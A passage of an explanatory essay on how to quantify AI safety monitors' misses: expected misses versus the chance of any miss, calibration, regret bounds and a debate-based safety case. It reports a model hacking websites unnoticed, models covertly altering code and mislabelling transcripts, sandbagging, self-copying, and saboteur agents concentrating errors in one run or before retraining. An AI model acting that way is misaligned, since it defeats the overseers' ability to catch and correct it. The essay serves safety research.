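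The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If it didn't stand out, catching one attempt might change nothing. He expects Anthropic to catch a model that consciously holds back, at least over time, but not one that simply lacks motivation. He agrees that the effects of such sandbagging are probably too small to be a serious problem now. He is least convinced about irreversible threats, particularly about whether Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself to outside computers.

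He also has evidence about how long detection can take. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. This weakens any argument that depends on correcting misses quickly, even when the harm is reversible in principle.

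In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant section in October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review therefore assesses Anthropic's evidence but adds no new evidence about how many misses each pathway to harm would require.

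In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is some evidence against frequent concentrated failures, which tend to be visible, but much weaker evidence against diffuse sandbagging, which could continue for months without causing anything people would call an incident.

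### Five questions that place a case

An operator can place a particular harm on the spectrum by asking the questions in this table. The answers are for two hypothetical cases. In one, a coding agent deletes a company's production database, the live store of its orders and customer accounts, and there is no backup. In the other, a research agent slightly degrades many of the results it produces.

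| Question | Deleted database, no backup | Slightly degraded research |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the harm? | No | Usually, by repeating the work |
| How much harm can one miss do? | Enough to end the business | Very little |
| How long do detection and correction take? | Detection takes minutes, but correction is impossible | Months, or nobody ever notices |
| How many misses does it take? | One | Many |
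| Would coordination make it worse? | Hardly, since one miss is enough | Yes, greatly |

The database is a clear high-stakes case, and it shows that fast detection helps little when nobody can repair the damage. But the answers depend on the safeguards around the agent. If the company makes a backup every hour and stores it where the agent can't reach it, a deletion destroys at most an hour of data and causes some downtime. The total harm then grows roughly in proportion to the number of deletions.

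If the agent can also delete the backup, Z is two. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each command, the chance that the classifier misses both deletions when the agent tries them is 1 in 1,000,000 if the misses are independent. But if the classifier misreads a request to "free up storage" as permission for both, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Deleting the backup does almost no harm while the database is intact, but it makes a later deletion of the database catastrophic. The operator should therefore estimate the damage from each miss by assuming the system is already in the worst state it could be in.

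The research case is low-stakes as long as the errors are small and unrelated. Suppose a company averages the results of 100 experiments and will make the wrong decision if the average is off by half a percentage point in the harmful direction. If each result is off by one point in a random direction, the average is typically off by only 0.1 points, and the chance of an error large enough to cause the wrong decision is less than one in a million. If the agent instead deliberately shifts results by one point in the harmful direction, it needs to alter only 50 of them to cause the wrong decision.

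Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which current models, acting as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The simulations do not show how often models would do this in real research, but they are a good reason not to assume that an agent's errors are random when it might have a motive.

How much a wrong label matters depends on what people use it for. Suppose a research agent labels the data for a classifier's calibration set, which should contain 999 unsafe actions. The developer then sets the threshold at the lowest score in the set. If the agent leaves out ten unsafe actions at random, the expected number of misses among the next 1,000 unsafe actions rises from 1 to about 1.01, and the chance of any miss rises from 50% to 50.3%. If it leaves out the ten with the lowest scores, the expected number rises to 11 and the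 chance of any miss rises to more than 99.9%.

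## Which guarantee fits a catastrophe that a single miss can cause?

A company with no backup of its production database can lose it only once. If the classifier misses the command that deletes the database, ten more misses that month add almost no harm, because the business is already ruined. The company therefore needs a limit on the chance of any miss.

Using the expected number of misses to estimate the average loss can give absurd results. Suppose the database is worth $10 million, which is everything the company has, and a single missed unsafe action would destroy it. The blind-spot classifier from earlier fails in only one month out of 100, but it has an expected ten misses a month. Multiplying those ten misses by $10 million gives an average monthly loss of $100 million, ten times what the company owns. The true average is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a month.

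The same mistake can lead the company to buy the wrong classifier. A classifier that averages one miss a month, with each miss independent of the others, looks ten times better than the blind-spot classifier by expected number of misses. But it has a 63% chance of ruining the company in a given month, compared with 1% for the blind-spot classifier.

This argument holds even for a decision-maker with no special dislike of risk. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) models one whose rewards add up and who can never leave a catastrophic state. When things are going well, the best strategy near catastrophe can be to accept smaller gains, because a catastrophe would forfeit all later rewards. When things are going badly and the safe action only delays catastrophe, the best strategy may be to gamble. The chance of a miss that an operator should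 accept therefore depends on how much future reward it could lose.

Irreversible harm also limits which safeguards can help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models irreversible catastrophes as occurring randomly at a constant rate of Λ per year, which monitoring cannot change. The average number of catastrophes in T years is ΛT, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−ΛT). At a rate of 0.1 per year, the model gives an average of three catastrophes in 30 years and a 95% chance of at least one.

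That conclusion follows from the assumption that monitoring leaves the rate unchanged, so it matters which safeguards change it. A log that someone reads the next morning cannot change the rate, but a waiting period before an irreversible action takes effect can, because someone may still cancel the action. A classifier that checks actions before they run can also change it.

### When both numbers are tiny

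One objection is that the choice hardly matters here. Anyone guarding against a catastrophe will want the chance of any miss to be 1% or less, and at that level it almost equals the expected number of misses if misses are independent. The developer might as well limit the expected number, which is easier to calculate and doesn't depend on how misses cluster.

This is largely right. If a developer can reduce the expected number of misses to 0.01 without making the agent much less useful, the chance of any miss is at most 1%, and the operator has no reason to ask for a different guarantee.

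But the chance of any miss can be small even when the expected number is not. The blind-spot classifier already has only a 1% chance of any miss in a month, though its expected number is 10. To reduce that number to 0.01, the developer would have to make the bad months a thousand times rarer, or one in every 100,000. An operator content with a 1% chance would then get a thousand times more safety than it asked for, usually with more safe actions blocked as a result.

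A developer can only take advantage of this with good evidence that misses cluster, such as calibration data on whole months. Without such evidence, limiting the expected number is safer. Wrongly assuming that misses cluster would make the chance of any miss look lower than it is, and in a high-stakes setting nobody can correct that mistake afterwards.

### How long the promise has to last

A limit on the chance of any miss also needs a horizon, the period or number of actions it covers. Suppose each action an agent takes has a one-in-a-million chance of being a catastrophic miss, independently of the others. This chance applies to every action, not just unsafe ones.

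| Actions taken | Expected number of misses | Chance of any miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.995% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The agent in the running example takes 100,000 actions a month, so it would reach the third row in ten months. If the developer knows the horizon in advance, the simplest approach is to divide the acceptable risk equally among the actions. A total risk of 1% over a million actions allows each action a 1 in 100 million chance of a miss.

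For a run with no fixed end, no constant chance is small enough. If errors are independent, a miss eventually becomes almost certain. The chance per action has to keep falling, and fast enough that the sum over all actions stays below δ, which here is the total chance of any miss that the operator will accept. One schedule that does this allows the k-th action a chance of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the first K chances sum to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always less than δ. By the union bound, the chance of any miss is then at most δ over a run of any length, whether or not the misses are independent.

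The schedule tightens quickly. If δ is 1%, the allowed chance of a miss is 0.5% for the first action, about 1 in a million for the 100th, about 1 in 100 million for the 1,000th and about 1 in 100 trillion for the millionth.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such schedules for an AI system that repeatedly modifies itself. The system adopts a proposed change only if it beats the current version in a statistical test, and an error means adopting a change that is no improvement. If the k-th test has an error probability of at most α_k, given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever adopting such a change is at most δ.

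This is practical for them because the data their test needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α_k. By their formula, the 1,000th test needs about 2.3 times as much data as the first to have a 90% chance of accepting an improvement of the same size. Calibrating a classifier takes much more data. To bring the average chance of missing the next unsafe action down to 1 in 100 million, the developer needs about 100 million calibration actions without a miss, 500,000 times as many as a 0.5% chance requires.

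Adding every new unsafe action to the calibration set would not solve the problem either. After n actions, the chance of missing the next one is 1/(n + 1), and the sum of these chances grows without limit. A guarantee over a fixed period is therefore more realistic for a calibrated classifier, although renewing a 1% guarantee every year still allows up to a 10% chance of a miss over a decade. An operator can make the same guarantee last longer by reducing the number of actions that could be catastrophic, such as by removing the agent's permission to delete databases.

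### An agent that can ask for help

So far, the chance of a miss on each action has come from a classifier calibrated in advance. An agent that learns while it works has a harder problem, because it can't try actions to find out which are catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when such an agent can keep its total chance of catastrophe low.

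At each of T steps, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, such as a human supervisor, who shows it what to do. The payoff at step t, μ_t, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Because each payoff already assumes a clean record so far, the product is exact even if the risks at different steps depend on each other. One minus the product corresponds to the chance of any miss.

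The agent never observes the payoffs, because we can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

Most research on online learning, in which an agent learns as it acts, seeks a weaker guarantee, that the average shortfall in payoff per step approaches zero. An agent could lose 1,000 units of payoff over a million steps and still have an average shortfall of only 0.001 units per step. If each payoff is the chance of surviving that step, an agent that falls that far short of a perfect mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

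Plaut and colleagues first prove that the goal is impossible in general. If the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another. There are many more sections than questions to the mentor, so the agent has to guess in most sections. But there are far fewer sections than steps, so the wrong guesses add up.

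For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, each wrong guess can have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent will still have only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through the whole run.

The positive result requires two additional assumptions. The first, "local generalization", is that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x changes the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. The second is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.

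Plaut and colleagues measure the simplicity of the class in one of two standard ways. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs. If it has only a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker condition, the inputs must also be random and not too concentrated in any small region.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm mostly follows a weighted vote among candidate policies and queries the mentor at occasional random steps to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. The vote keeps the number of mistakes small, and the queries about unfamiliar inputs keep each mistake from being very dangerous. A checking classifier could do the equivalent by referring an action to a person when it resembles nothing in the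 labelled data, even if the action's score looks safe.

If D is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2D+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4D+1)/(4D+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps with one dimension give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten dimensions, the regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks on 72% of steps. A coding agent's situation surely needs more than ten dimensions, so the theorem shows that the goal is achievable in principle but gives no usable guarantee for such an agent.

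The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance approaches 5%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that when no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

The same algorithm gives the same bound on regret when the payoffs are added instead of multiplied. With a perfect mentor, this additive regret is the sum of the chances of catastrophe at each step, so it corresponds to the expected number of misses. The objection that this number and the chance of any miss coincide when both are tiny is correct here, so it makes little difference which one the developer limits once the total risk approaches zero.

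### When a mistake changes everything that follows

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues consider an agent that must also do useful work. Some of its actions permanently limit what is possible later, and nobody resets it.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). However capable it is, the agent can't tell which is which before it acts. Some earlier work avoided the problem by comparing the agent with a good policy that starts from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place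 and made its own choices, so an agent that takes the wrong action falls further behind at every step.

The main step is to show that the agent's total loss of reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times its additive regret in the catastrophe model. The factor is about T because one bad action can ruin all the remaining steps. So if the total risk of catastrophe approaches zero, the average loss of reward per step does too.

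An agent can therefore do well on average only if its chance of any catastrophe is small. An agent with a fixed 5% chance of entering Hell on its first day would lose, on average, about 5% of the difference between Heaven and Hell, however well it behaved otherwise.

The resulting algorithm's total losses and number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)). Over a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 3% of the steps with one dimension and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and building a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. The agent also can't learn from near misses, whereas a person might learn from a bout of food poisoning.

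They interpret the additive version of the catastrophe model as minimising the "total amount of irreversible damage" rather than the probability of a single catastrophic event. That interpretation suits an agent that can permanently delete the files of many separate customers. Irreversible harm therefore calls for a limit on the chance of any miss when the first miss causes most of the harm, but not in every case.

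### The chance of having no fault at all

Nuclear shut-down systems and aircraft software must operate for long periods with little tolerance for failure. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and their colleagues at City University London argue that a low failure rate is often the wrong thing to demonstrate for such systems. Even a very low rate can make at least one failure likely over a long life, whereas the failure rate of fault-free software stays at zero however often it is used.

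Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe a system that must respond correctly to 10,000 independent demands over its life. An assessor could be 90% sure that it never fails by showing that its failure rate is at most about 1 in 100,000 per demand. A 90% probability that the software has no relevant fault gives at least the same assurance.

The difference grows with the system's lifetime. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) calculates that 99% confidence in no failures requires a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 for 100 demands, 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 demands and 1 in a million for 10,000. A 99% probability that the system has no fault gives that confidence for any number of demands.

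Now suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of a zero miss rate and a 10% chance of a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and the agent attempts 1,000 unsafe actions a month. After one month, the expected number of misses is 0.1 and the chance of any miss is 6.3%. After a year, the expected number is 1.2 and the chance is just under 10%. After ten years, the expected number is 12, but the chance is still just under 10%. It can never exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the classifier's miss rate is zero.

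The expected number of misses from this classifier rises every month, so the classifier keeps getting worse by the standard of a developer who limits only that number. For an operator that a single miss would ruin, later misses add no further harm, and almost all of the risk of a first miss falls within the first year.

A claim that software has no faults over a given range of demands still holds if the mix of demands within that range changes. A claim about its failure rate may not, because that rate depends on how often each kind of demand comes up. But a new tool whose commands fall outside the range would invalidate the no-fault claim.

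Strigini and Povyakalo don't think that a high probability of fault-freeness is enough by itself. If aircraft software has a 90% chance of being free of catastrophic faults, but would fail on 1% of flights if it had one, few people would want to fly on it. The developer also needs evidence that the failure rate would be low if there were a fault. That evidence can be fairly modest, because each year without a failure makes it more likely that the software has no fault, or only one that very rarely causes a failure.

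They calculate how much a clean record helps under the least favourable assumption about how often faulty software fails. If the initial probability that the software has no fault is 50%, a year without failures across a fleet of cars raises the chance of another such year to more than 80%. If the initial probability is 90%, that chance is more than 95%.

A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability of a zero failure rate then falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers should withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after a failure caused by its design. But the argument can't be used for the classifiers described so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published nonzero miss rates for theirs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, consider claims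 of a zero failure rate only for software simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

The argument is more promising for a simple safeguard behind the classifier, such as a database server that refuses every deletion request from the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and John Rushby for two-part systems that fail only if both parts fail. The probability that such a system fails on a random demand is at most the first part's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second part has a fault. This holds if the first part's failures are independent of whether the second has a fault.

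If the classifier misses 1 in 100 attempted deletions and the server's rule has a 1% chance of being flawed, at most 1 in 10,000 attempts gets through on average. Over 120,000 attempts, the expected number of misses could be as high as 12. But the chance of any miss is at most 1%, however many attempts the agent makes, because nothing gets through unless the rule is flawed. This 1% limit doesn't require the independence assumption.

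The 90% or 99% is hard to justify with evidence. An assessor can point to mathematical proofs, or to similar products from the same team that have never failed. But those products may still contain faults that nobody has triggered, and Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that few organisations have good data on how well their development methods prevent faults. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the theory. He notes that assessors can't simply count failures in critical software, because they expect to see none.

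### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A language model that answers billions of questions is too complex for a claim of perfection, and testing may never reveal its rarest failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore tries to predict those failures from less extreme cases. The paper studies harmful answers, but the same method could apply to a classifier whose verdicts vary from run to run.

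Instead of recording whether each test query produced a harmful answer, they estimate the probability that it would. A query that has never produced one might have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, and the difference is informative. Given these probabilities p₁ to p_n for n queries that each receive one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

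Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. It corresponds to the chance of any miss, and the sum of the same probabilities is the expected number of harmful answers.

The largest probabilities contribute most to the risk, and a big deployment will include queries worse than any in the test. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and extend it.

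On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer.

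Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 1,000 times as many queries in deployment as in testing. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

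For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a problem that testing has missed, but they are too imprecise for a guarantee. With an error that large, the true chance of any failure could be about 20% when the forecast is 1%.

The method also depends heavily on a few test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when deployment queries differ from test queries or when attackers adapt to the model. In most experiments on dangerous substances, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which understates the chance of getting harmful information because the model could word it differently.

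Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more worrying pattern on real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecast of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. Random error in fitting the line tends to make forecasts too high. But a forecast can be far too low if the risk rises faster among the rarest queries than the line predicts, or if testing includes no examples of a rare and dangerous kind of query.

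In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32% of prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecaster can learn about such attacks from ordinary prompts that carry little information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to make its worst failures lie closer to the line used for the forecast, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The result is promising, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters and most of the tasks were artificial.

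Another option is to search for rare cases and track how rare they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the worst 10%, three rounds reach responses that only 1 in 1,000 of the original prompts would produce. The method estimated how often models would produce extremely long or repetitive output with as few as 200 evaluations.

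The prompts in that study come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another direct method and suggests feeding its estimates into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. More precise estimates would reduce the noise in the line but would not reveal kinds of failure missing from the test set.

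## Which guarantee fits harm that builds up over many misses?

Suppose a research agent attempts 10,000 unsafe actions in a year. Each one that gets past the classifier does about $200 of damage, such as a slightly wrong result that someone later has to redo. A strict classifier that misses 1 in 1,000 lets ten through on average, and a lax one that misses 1 in 20 lets through 500. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 99.995% with the strict classifier and even closer to 100% with the lax one, so this chance is useless for choosing between them. The expected damage is $2,000 a year with the strict classifier and $100,000 with the lax one.

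An operator who wanted to keep the chance of any miss at 1% would need a miss rate of about 1 in a million. That would save less than $2,000 a year compared with the strict classifier, and the lower threshold could easily block more than $2,000 worth of useful work.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that even a very small failure rate leads to many failures over millions of uses, and concludes that making failures rare does not solve the problem. There would indeed be many failures, but they are tolerable if each does little harm and the harms simply add up. Großmann also gives reasons why they might not. An AI system that copies itself could spread one failure to many other systems, and competition could favour systems that perform well but behave worse, raising the failure rate over time. In either case, past averages would understate future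 harm.

When some misses do more damage than others, the average harm is the expected number of misses times the average damage from a *missed* action, which can be far from the average damage from an unsafe action. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 unsafe actions would each do $100 of damage and the other 100 would each do $10,000, for an average of about $200. Ten expected misses would cost $1,000 if they were all $100 actions and $100,000 if they were all $10,000 actions. A developer can avoid this problem by using conformal risk control to limit the average damage instead of the average number of misses.

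### Christiano's regret bound

Calibration assumes that future actions resemble past ones. In a low-stakes setting, where a handful of decisions never matters much, developers can also keep finding errors and retraining the system on them. Christiano's bound limits the total harm the system does during this process.

Let T be the number of decisions the system makes. As before, ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the delay, in decisions, before developers can retrain it.

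The losses from individual decisions add up exactly to the total shortfall compared with an aligned system, because the situation after one decision is the starting point for the next. If a project could have been worth $1,000, one bad decision reduces that to $900 and another reduces it to $850, the losses are $100 and $50 and the shortfall is $150. Online learning theory calls such a shortfall regret. Christiano's goal is to keep it below a constant multiple of

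ρk√T

The √T comes from a standard result about online gradient descent, a method that adjusts a system's parameters a little after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves that with a constant step size η the regret is at most

D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2

Here D is the largest distance between two allowed settings of the parameters, and L limits how steeply the loss can change with them. Larger steps reduce the left-hand term, which comes from starting in the wrong place, but increase the right-hand term, which comes from adjusting too much after each loss. Setting η = D/(L√T) minimizes their sum and makes the regret at most DL√T, so the bound on the average regret per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

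The theorem holds for any sequence of losses, even one an adversary chooses, so it does not need exchangeability. But it compares the system with the best fixed parameter setting in hindsight. If the work changes so much that no fixed setting does well throughout, low regret can still mean a lot of harm.

Christiano's factor of k is larger than necessary. Orabona credits Weinberger and Ordentlich with a method that amounts to running k learners in rotation, so that each receives its feedback by its next turn. Each learner handles T/k decisions and has regret proportional to √(T/k), so the total regret is proportional to k × √(T/k) = √(kT).

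This makes a large difference for the agent in the earlier example, which makes 500 decisions a day, can do at most $200 of damage with each and takes a week to correct. Over a year, k is 3,500, T is 182,500 and the agent can do at most $36.5 million of damage. If we set the unknown constant to 1, ρk√T is about $299 million, which is too high to rule out any possible amount of damage. It would fall below the maximum possible damage only after k² decisions, or about 67 years. The tighter bound, ρ√(kT), is about $5.1 million for the first year, or $1.9 million if the developers retrain the agent daily.

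Even the tighter bound keeps growing, reaching $16 million over ten years, although the average per decision falls from $28 to $9. A company whose income grows with the agent's work can accept that growth, but it is unacceptable when the harms are catastrophes, which is why Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero.

### The gap for neural networks

The √T result requires each loss to be convex in the system's parameters. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Neural network losses are not convex, and Christiano acknowledges that his bound is unproven for them. He argues, plausibly but without proof, that if training can't find the best parameters, this holds back aligned and misaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can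 find. His argument also requires that training find an aligned system about as easily as a misaligned one.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a √T regret bound for neural networks, but only for extremely wide ones whose parameters stay close to their starting values. Such a network responds almost linearly to small changes in its parameters, which makes its loss nearly convex. The required width grows with the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit, so doubling that number multiplies the width by about 70 billion.

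If computing time doesn't matter, convexity is unnecessary. One exercise in Orabona's book is to find a randomised algorithm whose regret is around √(dT ln T), where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of decisions, for bounded, non-convex losses that change gradually with the parameters. Again ignoring constants, a model with a billion parameters would have to make about 24 billion decisions before this bound was better than no guarantee. Christiano's bound is therefore a reason to expect retraining to work, but nobody can yet use it to quantify the harm a real agent will do.

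### Errors that retraining does not remove

Christiano's argument also assumes that developers can measure the loss from each decision perfectly. Buhl and colleagues drop this assumption in a footnote to their safety case, which gives the regret as a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T

The new symbol, ε′, is the share of decisions the system still gets wrong after training has gone as well as it can. The expected number of such errors is ε′T, and each does at most ρ of damage, so their average total damage is at most ρε′T. If ε′ is 1%, the agent in the example makes an average of 1,825 such errors a year, and their average total damage is at most $365,000.

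The cost of learning per decision shrinks towards zero, while the remaining errors still cost up to ρε′, or $2, per decision. Over a long enough deployment, the harm therefore depends mainly on the expected number of errors. The error rate is measured over all decisions, not only unsafe actions.

### The last step of the safety case

Buhl and colleagues train their research agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a model that imitates human judges picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The safety case makes four claims:

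1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim links the agent's error rate to safety. For research sabotage, Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent would need to take at least Z bad actions to get a false paper past the checks, and that its error rate makes Z bad actions unlikely within one isolated run.

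They describe the second half of that argument as straightforward. To support it, they would calculate the expected number of bad actions from probability distributions over the error rate, the number of actions and Z. The distributions are essential because the expected number alone leaves open a wide range of possibilities.

### Ten expected misses when fifty cause disaster

Suppose a run contains 10,000 unsafe actions, the expected number of misses is 10, and Z is 50. Each row of the table is consistent with these figures.

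| What the developer knows | Chance of 50 or more misses |
|---|---|
| Only that the expected number is ten | At most 20% |
| The miss rate has a 1 in 6 chance of being 0.6% and is otherwise zero | About 15% |
| The miss rate has a 1% chance of being 10% and is otherwise zero | About 1% |
| The threshold is the lowest of 999 calibration scores | About 0.85% |
| Misses are independent, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | At most 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

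The 20% comes from Markov's inequality, which divides the expected number by Z.

The last row uses a Chernoff bound, which applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of N. For any positive number a, N is at least Z exactly when e^(aN) is at least e^(aZ), so

P(N ≥ Z) ≤ E[e^(aN)] / e^(aZ)

The exponential grows so fast that a high count greatly raises the average on the right. If misses are independent, high counts are rare enough that the average is at most exp(μ(e^a − 1)), where μ is the expected number of misses. The bound is tightest when a is the logarithm of Z/μ, here ln 5, which gives e⁴⁰/5⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The actual probability is about ten times smaller.

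The Chernoff bound does not require full independence. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) proves that it also holds if the chance of a miss on each action stays below a fixed limit, whatever happened on earlier actions. A similar result in *Maker playing against an invisible Breaker* (2025), a paper about a mathematical game, implies that the chance of more than Z misses is below e^(−Z) if Z is at least seven times the largest expected number of misses that the limit allows.

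The condition fails when the developer is unsure of the miss rate, because one miss then makes the next more likely. In the table's third row, one miss raises the chance of another from 1 in 1,000 to 10%.

A developer can combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the chance of a miss never exceeds 1 in 1,000, whatever has happened before. By the union bound, the chance of 50 or more misses is at most 1% plus 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the developer is wrong about that limit, so more evidence for it is far more useful than a tighter calculation of what happens if it holds.

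The calibration row comes from the same ranking argument that gave the chance of any miss. If the threshold is the lowest of 999 calibration scores, at least 50 new actions get through only if the 50 lowest of all 10,999 scores belong to new actions. Under exchangeability, this has a probability of roughly (10,000/10,999)⁵⁰, or 0.85%. The chance of at least one miss is 91%, and reducing it to 1% would take 990,000 calibration actions, almost a thousand times as many. A low-stakes setting therefore needs far less calibration data, provided Z really is 50.

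### When the agent chooses its errors

The main objection to the safety case is that an agent's errors may not be random. An agent sabotaging research could make errors only where the judges wouldn't catch them. Even a few such errors could add up to a convincing but false paper.

Buhl and colleagues' worst-case assumption about Z already allows for well-chosen errors, and the resets stop the agent from building on earlier sabotage. Buhl and colleagues also keep training the agent during deployment, using debates about each of its actions, so that it always has an incentive to be truthful.

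The worst-case assumption covers how much harm each error does, but not how the errors are spread over runs. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in each of 100 runs and has an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000, it makes 1,000 errors. A saboteur could make all 1,000 in one run. The limit on the error rate therefore has to hold within every run, not just on average.

Continued training can help only if it is frequent enough. If the developers retrain after every 1,000 actions, the agent could use a new trick up to 1,000 times before the first correction, and 50 uses are enough to cause the harm. To protect a single run, the number of actions between retrainings, k, has to be smaller than the number of misses that causes the harm, Z. Retraining also can't correct errors that the judges never recognise, so the limit on those has to come from the second claim, about how often a well-trained debater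 is wrong.

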